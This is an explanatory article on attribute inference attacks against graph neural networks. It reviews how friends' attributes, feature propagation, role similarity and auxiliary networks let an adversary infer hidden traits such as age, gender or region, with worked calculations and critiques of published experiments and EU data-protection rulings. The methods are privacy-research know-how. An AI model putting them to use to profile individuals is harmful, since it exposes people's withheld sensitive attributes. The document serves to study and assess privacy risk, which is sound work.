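# Attribute inference attacks on graph models: what a trained model reveals about users' sensitive attributes

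## Graph models, sensitive attributes and what an adversary can know

An attribute inference attack uses a machine learning model trained on data about a person, or about people connected to them, to try to infer a fact that the person has withheld, such as their gender, age, location or a diagnosis. When the data form a network, such as friendships on a social platform or payments between accounts, the usual model is a graph neural network (GNN), which computes a description of each person from their own data and their contacts' data. *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?* (Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a health insurer that learns a prospective client's disease status and raises the premium.

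Connected people tend to resemble each other, which makes these attacks hard to judge. An adversary who correctly guesses a hidden attribute may have extracted it from the model or only inferred it from the person's friends. If information about the friends is enough to infer the attribute, withdrawing the model will not prevent the inference.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a social network the nodes are users, and an edge may stand for a friendship, a follow or a comment. In a recommender system the nodes are users and products, and the edges are purchases. *A Survey on Privacy in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) represents a graph as a set of nodes $V$, a set of edges $E$ and a feature matrix $X$ with one row per node and one column per feature. The row $x_u$ holds whatever the data owner has recorded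 about user $u$, such as postcode, number of logins and, if the owner collected it, the sensitive attribute. The neighbours of $u$ form the set $N(u)$.

An ordinary classifier handles each row alone. A GNN mixes rows along the edges, and this mixing is called message passing. One layer of it does two things for every node $u$. It combines the current representations of the neighbours into a single message, and then combines that message with the node's own representation:

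$$m_u^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_v^{(k)} : v \in N(u)\}\big)$$

$$h_u^{(k+1)} = \text{UPDATE}\big(h_u^{(k)},\, m_u^{(k)}\big)$$

The process starts from the raw features, so $h_u^{(0)} = x_u$. AGGREGATE has to turn a set of any size into one vector, for example by taking an average or a weighted average. UPDATE typically multiplies the node's own vector and the message by matrices of weights, which are adjusted during training, then adds the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The best-known architectures (GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT) differ mainly in how they define these two functions.

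After one layer, $h_u$ depends on the features of $u$'s friends, and after two it also depends on those of friends of friends. The final $h_u$ is the node embedding, a list of numbers that represents $u$. For classification, a last step converts the embedding into a probability for each class.

Engineers train GNNs to make predictions about nodes, edges or whole graphs. Khosla's *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* gives an example of each: predicting what a protein does (node), recommending a friendship (edge) and classifying a molecule as toxic or not (whole graph). The prediction target is usually something other than the sensitive attribute. For example, a platform can train a GNN to suggest friends without training it to predict anyone's religion.

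Whether training is transductive or inductive matters for privacy. In the transductive setting, the entire graph is available during training and only the test nodes' labels are missing, so a person whose label is missing still affects the weights through message passing. In the inductive setting, training excludes the test nodes and the edges that connect them to training nodes. Queries also matter, because a trained GNN performs message passing again each time someone runs it. As Khosla stresses, its prediction for a node can therefore change with the edges supplied at query time, even though the weights are fixed.

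### User U and homophily

Suppose a user, U, hides a yes/no attribute that the platform would record as 1 or 0. U's four friends have the values 1, 1, 1 and 0.

A very simple layer might add half of a node's own value to half of its friends' average. U's friends average 0.75. If the platform holds U's true value and feeds it in, the layer gives 0.875 when that value is 1 and 0.375 when it is 0. If the platform has replaced U's entry with a neutral 0.5, the layer gives 0.625 in both cases. A real GNN has many features and learned weights, which make U's value harder to read from its output, but the same quantities go into it.

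How much the 0.75 says about U depends on homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share attribute values. A high share of links between people with the same value does not establish it, because a lopsided population produces such links by chance. The standard measure, the assortativity coefficient, corrects for this:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i e_{ii} - \sum_i a_i^2}{1 - \sum_i a_i^2}$$

Here $e_{ii}$ is the fraction of links that join two members of group $i$, and $a_i$ is the fraction of link ends that belong to group $i$. Suppose each of two values accounts for half of the link ends, and 75% of links join people with the same value. Then $r = (0.75 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.5$, which is considerable homophily. Now suppose that 90% of link ends belong to people with value 1. If links formed at random, 82% of them would join people with the same value ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), so a network with that share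 has $r = 0$. In such a network, the best guess for U is 1 whatever values U's friends have.

A negative $r$ can be informative too. In a network of heterosexual couples, knowing one partner's gender reveals the other's. The value of $r$ can also differ greatly between attributes in the same network. American social networks divide strongly by race and ethnicity and less so by gender, so a result for one attribute does not carry over to another.

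### The formal definition

Olatunji and colleagues define the attack as filling in a matrix. A GNN $\Phi$ has been trained on a graph $(V, E)$ with a feature matrix $X$. The adversary receives $X^*$, a copy of $X$ in which the sensitive attributes of some nodes $V' \subset V$ are hidden. The adversary also has black-box access to $\Phi$, so it can send queries and see predictions, and has to reconstruct the hidden entries. These may be binary or continuous, and more than one column may be missing.

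Black-box access is only one possibility, and a slightly wider form of the definition covers the others. Let $O_\Phi$ stand for whatever the adversary can obtain from the model, $G_{adv}$ for the part of the graph the adversary knows, and $D_{aux}$ for auxiliary data, meaning other nodes or graphs, often with their sensitive attributes known. An attack is then a procedure

$$\mathcal{A}(X^*, G_{adv}, D_{aux}, O_\Phi) \rightarrow \hat{s}_v \quad \text{for each target node } v \in V'$$

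where $\hat{s}_v$ is the guess at $v$'s sensitive attribute.

This definition does not require the adversary to use $O_\Phi$. An adversary who ignores the model and guesses that U has the value 1 because three of U's four friends do has carried out a successful attribute inference attack if the guess is correct. The success rate alone is therefore weak evidence about the model. It has to be compared with the same adversary's success rate without $O_\Phi$, which comes from imputation, the filling in of missing values from known data and its correlations.

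Several related attacks have different targets. In membership inference, the adversary tries to determine whether a particular node was in the training data. In link inference, or link stealing, the adversary tries to determine whether an edge joins two particular nodes. In group property inference, the adversary tries to learn an aggregate fact about the training graph, such as whether it contains more men than women. *Group Property Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (Wang and Wang, 2022) studies this last attack.

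### Where the information comes from

"The model leaks U's attribute" can mean quite different things, depending on what the data owner did with the attribute before training. To tell them apart, it helps to imagine changing U's recorded value, keeping the friendships and everything else the same, and retraining the model to see whether its outputs differ.

**U's own value went into training.** In this own-value case, the outputs can change when U's recorded value flips from 1 to 0, and a leak has its ordinary meaning, that information has travelled from U's record to the adversary. It can travel by two routes. The weights may have absorbed something specific to U during training, or the platform may run the finished model on its stored graph, which makes U's value a direct input even if the model memorised nothing. Message passing widens the second route because it also carries U's value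 into the embeddings of all four friends, and a second layer carries it back to U. Deleting U's row from a file of embeddings before publishing it therefore doesn't remove every trace of U's value. Differential privacy is aimed at this sort of leak. It guarantees that adding or removing one protected unit changes the distribution of outputs only slightly.

**The friends' values remain in the computation after U's value is removed.** In this neighbour-value case, U's true value has no effect on the computation, so the toy layer gives 0.625 in both worlds. An adversary who knows the formula and the placeholder can work back from 0.625 to the friends' average of 0.75, then use homophily to guess U's value. The model leaks a blend of the friends' values, and how much that matters depends on what the adversary already knew. If the four friends display the attribute on their public profiles, the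 0.75 adds nothing new. If they gave it to the platform in confidence, the model reveals something the adversary could not otherwise get, and exposes U along with them. U cannot prevent this by deleting data, because U has already deleted the only value U controls.

**The attribute never entered the model**, perhaps because the platform never collected it. In this correlation-only case, changing anyone's true value while holding the friendships and other features fixed leaves every output unchanged. The embeddings can still separate people by the attribute, because a model trained to predict friendships tends to place connected people close together, and connected people tend to be alike. An adversary who knows the attribute for some users can learn which regions of the embedding space correspond to each value and apply the pattern to U. A leak here means that the model has made an existing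 correlation easier to exploit, for example by condensing a friendship graph that the adversary could not see, rather than that it has exposed a record of the attribute.

Whether this last case counts as a privacy violation depends partly on how privacy is defined. Zhang and colleagues say private data analysis aims to ensure that anything one can learn about a member of a database through a privacy-preserving interface could also be learned without access to the database. They mention a medical database for studying whether smoking causes cancer. If the study finds that it does, an insurer can draw conclusions about every smoker, including those who took no part. By the standard of differential privacy, the study has not breached the privacy of those who took no part. Smokers who face higher premiums may still consider it a violation, as may U in the case above.

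Published definitions often don't specify which case they cover. Zhang and colleagues' survey defines the attack as reconstructing missing attributes from partial information about a record and access to the model, but does not specify whether the model was trained with those attributes. In the definition from Olatunji and colleagues, $\Phi$ is trained on the complete matrix, which is the own-value case. Their description of the experiments matches this, because they pick 100 target nodes at random from the training set. But when they explain why knowing the true graph helped so little with binary attributes, they say that these nodes are disjoint from the training nodes. The two statements contradict each other, and if the second is correct, the experiment does not test whether a model memorises the values in its training data.

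Membership inference is commonly used as a proxy for stronger violations such as attribute inference. Khosla describes it this way, arguing that an adversary who cannot tell whether someone was in the training data will find it much harder to reconstruct that person's hidden properties. This is reasonable in the own-value case but fails in the correlation-only case. There, a model that passes a membership test may still make attributes easy to infer, because the adversary can apply the learned pattern to a person who joined the network after training ended, as long as the model produces an embedding for that person.

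### Inferred attributes in data protection law

European law has moved towards treating data as sensitive if sensitive facts can be inferred from them. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, among others, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In case C-184/20, decided on 1 August 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. It held that such a name can reveal sexual orientation and that publishing it therefore falls under Article 9, a reading that Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* calls very broad. The case is relevant to graph models because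 the sensitive fact could be inferred from a single edge in a social graph.

Later rulings have taken the same approach. After the CJEU's October 2024 judgment in case C-21/23, a court in Wiesbaden rejected the Hessian data protection authority's view that shopping-cart data are sensitive only when a company processes them to reveal health or sex life, according to PPC Land's *German court finds shopping cart data may qualify as sensitive under GDPR*. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2026), on the online naming of athletes who broke anti-doping rules, repeats that data concern health if they can reveal a person's health through "an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction". Under that judgment, the name of a banned substance is generally not enough on its own, though it may be enough in combination with other information about the athlete.

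Under that test, it should matter little which of the three cases above produced the information. An embedding tied to an identifiable user could qualify even if the platform never collected the attribute. But none of these rulings concerned a probability computed from other people's records, so it is unclear how reliable such a guess must be before it "reveals" anything. Researchers also use "sensitive" more broadly than the law does. Gender, age and location, all common targets in attack experiments, are personal data but are not listed in Article 9.

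A leaked draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would have narrowed this rule by limiting the special categories to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* reports that the published proposal left this change out. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. They will negotiate with the European Parliament next.

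### Stating a threat

Calling a model safe or unsafe means little without specifying who the attacker is and what they have to work with. The most visible part of that specification is the attacker's kind of access to the model. Wang and Wang describe realistic ways that embeddings, predictions and parameters could be exposed: a data owner uploads embeddings to an outside service such as Google's Embedding Projector, sends predicted probabilities to a commercial optimisation solver, or shares a whole model on an online platform. It is also easy to imagine an attacker who sees only the predicted labels.

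| Access | What the adversary receives | A realistic adversary | What this adversary may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | One vector for each user | An analytics contractor to whom the platform uploads embeddings for visualisation | The weights, the raw features, the friendship graph |
| Full predictions | A probability for every class | A paying customer of a prediction service, or an outside firm that uses the probabilities to plan deliveries or offers | The weights and the embeddings |
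| Labels only | The winning class, with no probabilities | An advertiser whose dashboard shows only the segment assigned to each user | Any measure of how confident the model is |
| Parameters | The architecture and the trained weights | Anyone who downloads the model from a public sharing platform | The private graph and features behind the training |

Labels contain strictly less information than full predictions, but the other rows cannot be ranked by how much access they give. The contractor with a file of embeddings may have no weights. The person who downloads the weights can compute embeddings for any graph they can supply, but cannot reproduce the platform's own embeddings without its graph. Both Olatunji and colleagues and Wang and Wang group embeddings and weights under white-box access, which means access to a model's parameters or internal values. Olatunji and colleagues add that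 white-box access is hard to obtain because companies guard their intellectual property. This is a fair point about weights but a weaker one about embeddings, which companies may pass on because they look like meaningless numbers.

Papers on black-box attacks seldom make clear who supplies the features. In the attacks of Olatunji and colleagues, the adversary fills U's missing entry with a guess, submits it with U's other features and some edges, and checks how confident the model is in its prediction. The query doesn't include U's true value, so only the model's weights could contain it. If a service instead accepts a user's name and runs the model on its own stored graph, the true value may be among the inputs. A test of one kind of service is therefore poor evidence about the other.

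**Knowledge of the graph.** The adversary may know all, some or none of the friendships. Olatunji and colleagues test both extremes. An adversary without the graph builds a substitute, called a KNN graph, by linking each node to the $k$ nodes with the most similar features. Khosla argues that real adversaries mostly fall in between, and gives the example of contact tracing, where investigators start from a few patients and follow their contacts. An outsider might know the wider population quite well without knowing which contacts the investigators followed.

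Attacks differ in how many sensitive values the adversary already knows. Olatunji and colleagues consider two settings in which the adversary knows every non-sensitive attribute. The adversary knows none of the sensitive values in the first setting and half of them in the second. The second is often the more natural assumption for a social network, where many people publish what others hide. Knowing some sensitive values strengthens both the attack and inference without the model. Wang and Wang observe that attribute inference depends heavily on the adversary knowing the attribute for part of the original graph, and on a strong correlation between the attribute and the label the model predicts.

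**Auxiliary data and its distribution.** An adversary who has no part of the target graph may use a separate network, called a shadow graph, to train an imitation of the target model and practise the attack. This should work better the more closely the shadow graph resembles the target. In Wang and Wang's experiments on group properties, a black-box adversary with a fifth of the training graph answered yes/no questions about the make-up of the nodes with an accuracy between 0.9 and 1. When the adversary practised on Facebook data and attacked a model of Pokec, another social network, accuracy on whether men outnumber women reached 0.66. Papers that split a single network at random into auxiliary and target data therefore report results under conditions that favour the adversary.

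An attack can test whether a model memorised anything only if the targets' own values were used in training; attacks on other people test how well the learned pattern generalises. This distinction is less clear in the transductive setting, because unlabelled nodes also take part in training. Describing the targets as "test nodes" is therefore not enough. Readers also need to know whether the targets' features and edges were present during training, and whether those features included the sensitive attribute.

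A complete statement of a threat to U might be as follows. The adversary is a contractor who has the platform's embeddings, can see U's friend list, knows the attribute for half of all users, including U's four friends, and has no other network to develop the attack on. The platform blanked U's value before training but left the friends' values in. Even without the embeddings, this contractor would know that three of U's four friends have the value 1.

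## Inferring attributes from neighbours without the model

Researchers were predicting hidden profile details from friend lists years before anyone attacked a GNN. Their results give a first idea of what the contractor in U's case could learn without embeddings. Success ranged from no better than guessing to nearly perfect, depending on the attribute and how the attacker used the links.

### What friend lists reveal

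Zheleva and Getoor (2009), in *To Join or Not to Join*, studied 9,179 users of the photo-sharing site Flickr and the Facebook profiles of 1,598 first-year students at a small college. They treated a random half of the profiles as private and tried to predict the country of the Flickr users and the gender of the students. The obvious method, giving each person the most common value among their friends with public profiles, was barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common value overall. It was correct for 28.4% of Flickr users, compared with 27.7% for the baseline, and for 50.2% of students, compared with 50.0%.

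Near-zero homophily explains the gender result, since only 49.9% of the friendships joined students of the same gender. On Flickr, 23.5% of links joined people from the same country, and the method assigned most users to the United States. Zheleva and Getoor suggest that the skew in the whole population may have carried over into people's circles of friends.

Zheleva and Getoor got far more from the same links by giving a standard classifier each person's full list of friends, as one yes/no input for every possible friend, and training it on the public profiles. Accuracy rose to 56.5% for country and 68.6% for gender. Friendships carried information about gender even though friends were no more likely than chance to share it, probably because the classifier learns about each friend's circle. If most of a student's known friends are women, another friend of that student is probably a woman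 too, whatever the student's own gender. An adversary who only counts the values of U's friends misses this. For political views, the classifier did not significantly beat the baseline (58.1% against 56.5%).

Group membership was more revealing than friendship on both sites. It predicted country with 63.5% accuracy and gender with 73.4%, with shared favourite books, music and films serving as the "groups" for gender. When the classifier used only Flickr groups dominated by one country, its accuracy reached 83.6%, but it could make predictions for only about half of the private profiles. Hiding a friend list is an imperfect remedy, because an adversary can partly rebuild it from friends who leave their own lists public.

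Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues (2010), in *You Are Who You Know*, looked for dense communities instead. One of their networks consisted of 1,220 undergraduates at Rice University, with friendships from Facebook and attributes from the university's directories. The method starts from a set $A$ of people known to share a value, such as the members of one dormitory, and scores it by

$$C = \frac{e_{AA}}{e_{AA} + e_{AB}} - \frac{e_A}{e_A + e_B}$$

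Here $e_{AA}$ is the number of links inside $A$, and $e_{AB}$ is the number between $A$ and $B$, the set of everyone else. $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the total numbers of links that touch each set. The first fraction is the share of $A$'s links that stay inside it, and the second is the share expected if links were independent of the grouping. The algorithm repeatedly adds the person who raises $C$ most, and stops when adding anyone else would not raise it. It then predicts that everyone it added shares the value.

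Given 20% of the members of a residential college (a dormitory community at Rice), the algorithm found over 80% of the other members, and over 95% of the people it named did belong to the college. Membership was easy to infer even though it had nothing to do with students' tastes. Rice assigns students to colleges at random, so the friendships that revealed membership must have come from living together.

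The algorithm failed to infer academic major, even though friends shared a major 2.33 times as often as chance would predict, a higher ratio than for year of entry (1.97), which it could infer. There were 52 majors, so the chance rate was very low. Mislove and colleagues' figures imply that roughly one friendship in ten joined students with the same major, compared with about half for residential college. Most of U's friends can therefore have a different value from U even when friends share an attribute much more often than chance would predict.

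Their often-repeated summary, that knowing 20% of users is enough to infer the rest with over 80% accuracy, is easy to misread. In the experiment that predicted everyone's value at once, the 80% comes from normalised mutual information, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two groupings match, not from the proportion of people classified correctly. Outside the university, among 7,203 groups of Facebook users in New Orleans who listed the same attribute, only 92 formed communities strong enough for Mislove and colleagues to consider significant. Given a quarter of the members of those 92 groups, the algorithm found about 75% of the rest at 35% precision, meaning that 35% of the people it named could be confirmed as members. This somewhat understates its precision, because people who left the attribute blank counted as errors.

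Adding other public data helps. Gong and Liu (2016), in *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*, combined friendships with behaviour, such as the pages people liked and the apps they reviewed. In a dataset of 1.1 million users, their attack correctly inferred the cities where 57% of users had lived. When limited to the half of users for whom its confidence was highest, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. That restriction is acceptable to an identity thief who can target anyone, but not to an insurer interested in U, unless U is in the confident half.

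### The neighbour calculation

The contractor knows that four of U's friends have the values 1, 1, 1 and 0. Suppose that half the population has each value, that each friend shares U's value with probability 0.7, and that the friends' values are independent once U's value is fixed. The contractor can estimate the 0.7 from friendships between users whose values are public. When the two values are equally common, a probability of 0.7 corresponds to an assortativity coefficient of 0.4.

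If U has the value 1, the chance of seeing these friends is $0.7^3 \times 0.3$. If U has the value 0, it is $0.3^3 \times 0.7$. The prior odds are even, so the odds that U has the value 1 are

$$\frac{0.7^3 \times 0.3}{0.3^3 \times 0.7} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^2 \approx 5.4$$

The probability is about 0.84. The friend with value 0 cancels one of the three friends with value 1, leaving two. The contractor can make this estimate without opening the file of embeddings.

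The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If homophily is weaker and a friend shares U's value with probability 0.55, the same four friends give a probability of only 0.60 that U has the value 1. At 0.5, the friends' values give no information about U's. Below 0.5, a friend having the value 1 is evidence that U does not, and at 0.3 the probability that U has the value 1 falls to 0.16.

Independence is a strong assumption, because U's friends often know each other. Suppose the three friends with value 1 are siblings who would always share a value, perhaps a religion. They then count as one piece of evidence, which the fourth friend cancels, so the probability returns to 0.5. Most groups of friends fall between full independence and this case, so an adversary who treats them as independent will be overconfident.

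When a value is rare, the prior odds change and the 0.7 can no longer apply to everyone. Suppose that 10% of people have the value 1, that everyone has four friends, and that people with the value 1 share it with 40% of their friends on average. Because each friendship between the two groups counts once for each group, only about 7% of the friends of people with value 0 can have the value 1. Each friend with value 1 now multiplies the odds by 6, and each friend with value 0 multiplies them by about 0.64. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, U's friends give a probability of 0.94 that U has the value 1. But U would be unusual. Nearly half of the people with value 1 (48%) have at most one friend who shares it, and the calculation wrongly assigns all of them the value 0. Overall accuracy is 93%, against 90% for guessing 0 every time, but this single figure hides both the strong evidence about U and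 the many people with value 1 whom the method misses.

Zheleva and Getoor chose the private profiles at random, and Mislove and colleagues chose their known users at random. Real people may be more likely to hide a stigmatised value than an ordinary one. If so, zeros would be overrepresented among U's visible friends, and the adversary would underestimate the chance that U has the value 1.

### Feature propagation

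The neighbour calculation uses only friends whose values are known. If most of U's friends hide theirs, an adversary can first estimate those values from the friends' own friends. The survey *Privacy in Social Media* (2018) describes an early algorithm that estimated ages this way, working outwards from friends to friends of friends. It also says that Bayesian inference, the kind of reasoning used for U above, does not scale to networks with millions of users.

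Feature propagation does scale. Rossi, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Feature Propagation in Learning on Graphs*, introduced it to fill gaps in the data that a GNN takes as input, but an adversary can use it without any GNN. Let $A$ now be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each pair of friends and a 0 for every other pair, and let $d_u$ be the number of friends $u$ has, known as the degree. The algorithm uses a normalised version of the matrix,

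$$\tilde{A} = D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}, \qquad \tilde{A}_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}} \text{ if } u \text{ and } v \text{ are friends, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $D$ is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal. The procedure is short:

1. Write the attribute as a column $x$, with known values in place and 0 (or anything else) in the gaps.
2. Replace $x$ with $\tilde{A}x$, so that each person's new value is a weighted sum of their friends' values.
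3. Restore the known values, which step 2 has overwritten.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the column stops changing.

Suppose U's fourth friend, W, also hides the attribute. W's other three friends all have the value 0, and everyone here has four friends, so every weight is 1/4. The first round gives U a value of 0.75 and W a value of 0. U's value raises W to 0.19 in the second round, and W's raises U to 0.80 in the third. The values converge to 0.8 for U and 0.2 for W. Rossi and colleagues prove that the procedure always converges on a connected graph, whatever starting values the missing attributes are given. Forty rounds were enough on every dataset they tried, and processing a network of about 2.5 million nodes and 123 million edges took around 10 seconds on one graphics processor.

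The method is often described as averaging over neighbours, which is accurate only when everyone has the same number of friends. If each of the four known friends in the original case has 16 friends, the weights fall to $1/\sqrt{4 \times 16} = 1/8$, and U's value falls from 0.75 to 0.375. An adversary who reads anything above 0.5 as a 1 would now guess wrong, even though three of the four friends have the value 1. Recording the two values as +1 and −1 avoids this mistake, since U's result is then positive (0.25). The output is a score, and turning it into a probability requires people whose true values are known.

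The mathematics behind the method shows where this comes from. Propagation finds the missing values that minimise the Dirichlet energy, a measure of how sharply values change across links:

$$\ell(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top (I - \tilde{A})x = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{(u,v) \in E}\left(\frac{x_u}{\sqrt{d_u}} - \frac{x_v}{\sqrt{d_v}}\right)^2$$

with each friendship counted once. Friends' values move closer together, but only after division by the square root of each person's degree. The method therefore has homophily built in as an assumption. Where opposites connect, as in the network of heterosexual couples, it will be confidently wrong.

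It also treats each attribute separately, so U's occupation and postcode do not improve the estimate of U's age, although they might be better evidence than U's friends. *Mitigating Structural Overfitting* (2025) makes the related criticism that the estimates are biased towards the existing links and ignore the pattern of the real features.

In their best-known result, Rossi and colleagues found that with 99% of the features missing, GNNs that used propagated features lost only about 4% of their accuracy on average. This was accuracy at the GNN's own task, such as sorting papers by subject. Rossi and colleagues point out that good predictions do not require recovering the features themselves, so the 4% does not measure how well an adversary could recover someone's age. More relevant evidence comes from Olatunji and colleagues, who directly compared their black-box attacks on GNNs with methods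 for estimating missing values and found that the attacks generally leaked no more.

### People in similar positions

Two people who have never met can resemble each other because they occupy similar positions in a network. Older and younger users tend to have social circles of different sizes. If U has 400 friends on a platform where most users over 50 have fewer than 100, an adversary could use that count as evidence of U's age without knowing who the friends are.

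Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy Vulnerabilities*, measured this effect alongside ordinary homophily. For each user $i$ with sensitive value $z_i$, they define two ratios:

$$R_i^{\text{prox}} = \frac{|\{j \in N(i) : z_j = z_i\}|}{|N(i)|}, \qquad R_i^{\text{role}} = \frac{|\{j : d_j \approx d_i,\ z_j = z_i\}|}{|\{j : d_j \approx d_i\}|}$$

The proximity ratio is the share of $i$'s friends who have the same value as $i$. The role ratio is the same share among all other users with a similar number of friends. If U's true value is 1 and three of U's four friends also have the value 1, U's proximity ratio is 0.75. If 60 of the 100 other users with about four friends have the value 1, U's role ratio is 0.6. This role ratio is informative only if the share of the whole population with the value 1 differs from 0.6.

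The attack has no target model, and the adversary trains their own GNNs. One GNN processes the whole network, and another processes each person's immediate surroundings as a separate small graph and averages the results. The attack then combines the two predictions, using estimates of the two ratios as weights. Computing the ratios exactly would require the hidden values, so the attack starts with constant estimates and updates them from its own predictions during training.

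Yuan and colleagues tested the attack on a network of 403 NBA players and on two samples of about 67,000 users each from Pokec, a Slovak social network. The adversary knew the sensitive attribute for a random 10% of people and had to infer it for the rest. The results for age are accuracies across four age bands, and the others are AUC scores. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random person with the attribute value above a random person without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

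| What the attack uses | Age, Pokec-n (accuracy) | Region, Pokec-n (AUC) | Country, NBA (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's own features only | 54.0% | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Community detection, after Mislove and colleagues | 34.2% | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| GNN on the whole network | 65.2% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| GNN on each person's surroundings | 65.3% | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Both GNNs | 66.7% | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The large gap between the top row and the GNN rows shows that someone who knows the links learns far more about region and country than someone who knows only the individual profiles. Community detection, which worked well for Rice's dormitories, does poorly here, and for age it does worse than ignoring the network.

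The evidence that position matters separately is weaker. Adding the second GNN improves the results by only about 1 to 1.5 percentage points over the whole-network GNN, and for age the difference is within the variation between repeated runs. The second GNN also doesn't isolate position, because a person's surroundings include their friends and all the friends' non-sensitive features, from which the model can pick up ordinary homophily. Yuan and colleagues prove that people with similar surroundings receive similar representations, but the proof assumes that all nodes have identical features, which isn't true of the data they tested.

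An adversary with only part of the network does somewhat worse. On the NBA data, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.80 when Yuan and colleagues kept only a community covering about 70% of the players, and to 0.75 when the community covered about 40%.

### Taipan: learning from a different network

All the methods so far require the sensitive values of some people in U's network. If the platform deletes everyone's age and gender before releasing its friendship graph for research, neither the neighbour calculation nor feature propagation can work. An adversary might still have a second network in which ages and genders are visible, perhaps from a data breach or a public repository, and could use it to learn how these attributes relate to friendships and other features.

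*Taipan* (Song and Palanisamy, 2026) presents an attack for this situation. The adversary knows the target network's links and non-sensitive features, as well as the possible values of each sensitive attribute, and has an auxiliary network that includes sensitive values. The adversary never queries a model trained on the target's data. The attack infers several attributes at once, on the theory that they are connected, so that knowing someone's age, for example, helps infer their marital status. It is restricted to homophilic networks.

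Taipan's first module, Hierarchical Attack Knowledge Routing, trains on the auxiliary network. It clusters the sensitive attributes by similarity and trains several GNNs, called experts. Some experts are shared by all attributes, some by the attributes in one cluster, and some are specific to a single attribute. Small gating networks set each expert's weight, and a separate output layer predicts each attribute. This design is meant to share useful information between related attributes without letting an easy one dominate training. Each expert also has its own adjustable numbers, called pretext tokens, which rescale its inputs or outputs.

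The second module, Prompt-guided Attack Prototype Refinement, adapts the trained attack to the target network. It freezes everything except the pretext tokens, then proceeds as follows:

1. Predict the attributes of everyone in the target network, and keep the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold.
2. Treat those predictions as if they were true values, and adjust the tokens on them together with the auxiliary data, so that the attack does not forget what it learned there.
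3. For each attribute value, compute a prototype, the average embedding of the people who have it or appear to have it.
4. Compare the remaining, uncertain people with the prototypes, and adjust the tokens so that each of them matches one prototype more decisively.

Such a procedure can add confident but wrong predictions to the training data. Song and Palanisamy found that most of the improvement came within the first few adjustment steps, after which results fluctuated or got slightly worse.

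The Taipan experiments used four networks. Pokec-n and Pokec-z are samples from different Slovak provinces, with friendships as edges and region, gender and age as sensitive attributes. German covers 1,000 bank clients, with marital status, gender and age as sensitive attributes. Credit covers 30,000 credit card users, with marital status and age as sensitive attributes. The edges in German and Credit join clients with similar accounts or payment behaviour, so they contain little that an adversary could not compute from the features. Results on these two networks therefore show little about what friendships reveal.

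The paper also reports "homophily" of 61% to 80% for the four networks, which is hard to interpret without a correction for chance. In Credit, one attribute has about ten people with the common value for each person with the rare one, so random links would join people with the same value about 84% of the time.

The three baselines are random guessing in proportion to how common each value is, a separate GNN trained for each attribute without Taipan's clusters or adaptation, and Taipan without its second module. None uses features without the network, so the experiments cannot show how much the links contribute. The table gives the average AUC across attributes, as a range over three types of GNN (GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN). In the first four rows, the auxiliary and target data are halves of the same network.

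| Auxiliary and target data | Guessing by frequency | Separate models | Taipan |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, split | 0.54 | 0.56–0.69 | 0.67–0.73 |
| Credit, split | 0.50 | 0.63–0.75 | 0.60–0.66 |
| Pokec-n, split | 0.48 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.71–0.77 |
| Pokec-z, split | 0.50 | 0.78–0.83 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Pokec-n to Pokec-z | 0.51 | 0.67–0.73 | 0.64–0.66 |
| Credit to German | 0.46 | 0.44–0.52 | 0.51–0.54 |

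When the auxiliary and target data come from the same network, the separate models have a higher average AUC than Taipan in 8 of 12 comparisons. But Taipan gets fewer individual attributes wrong in all 12, has a higher F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) in 10, and is usually better at predicting all of a person's attributes correctly. These three measures depend on the cut-off above which a score counts as a "yes", whereas AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked. A better cut-off might let the separate models make up some of the difference.

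The move from Pokec-n to Pokec-z is the most realistic test, because an adversary could plausibly have data from one part of a social network and want to attack another. Song and Palanisamy write that Taipan consistently outperforms the separate models here, but its AUC is lower with all three types of GNN. With two of the three, it also gets more individual attributes wrong. It does better on F1 and has a smaller gap between its best and worst attributes, which they present as greater stability. That stability may be of no use to an adversary. With GraphSAGE, the reported averages and gaps imply that the separate models reach an AUC of at least 0.85 on their best attribute, while Taipan reaches at most 0.83 on its best. Taipan's gap is smaller partly because it does worse on the easiest attribute to infer.

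From Credit to German, the attack essentially fails. Its average AUC of between 0.51 and 0.54 is close to guessing, and Song and Palanisamy's data split leaves only about 100 German clients for testing, so chance could easily produce such a result. They still describe Taipan as effective in this setting. Its F1 scores range from 0.66 to 0.74, but random guessing by frequency scores 0.66 because the values are so unevenly distributed.

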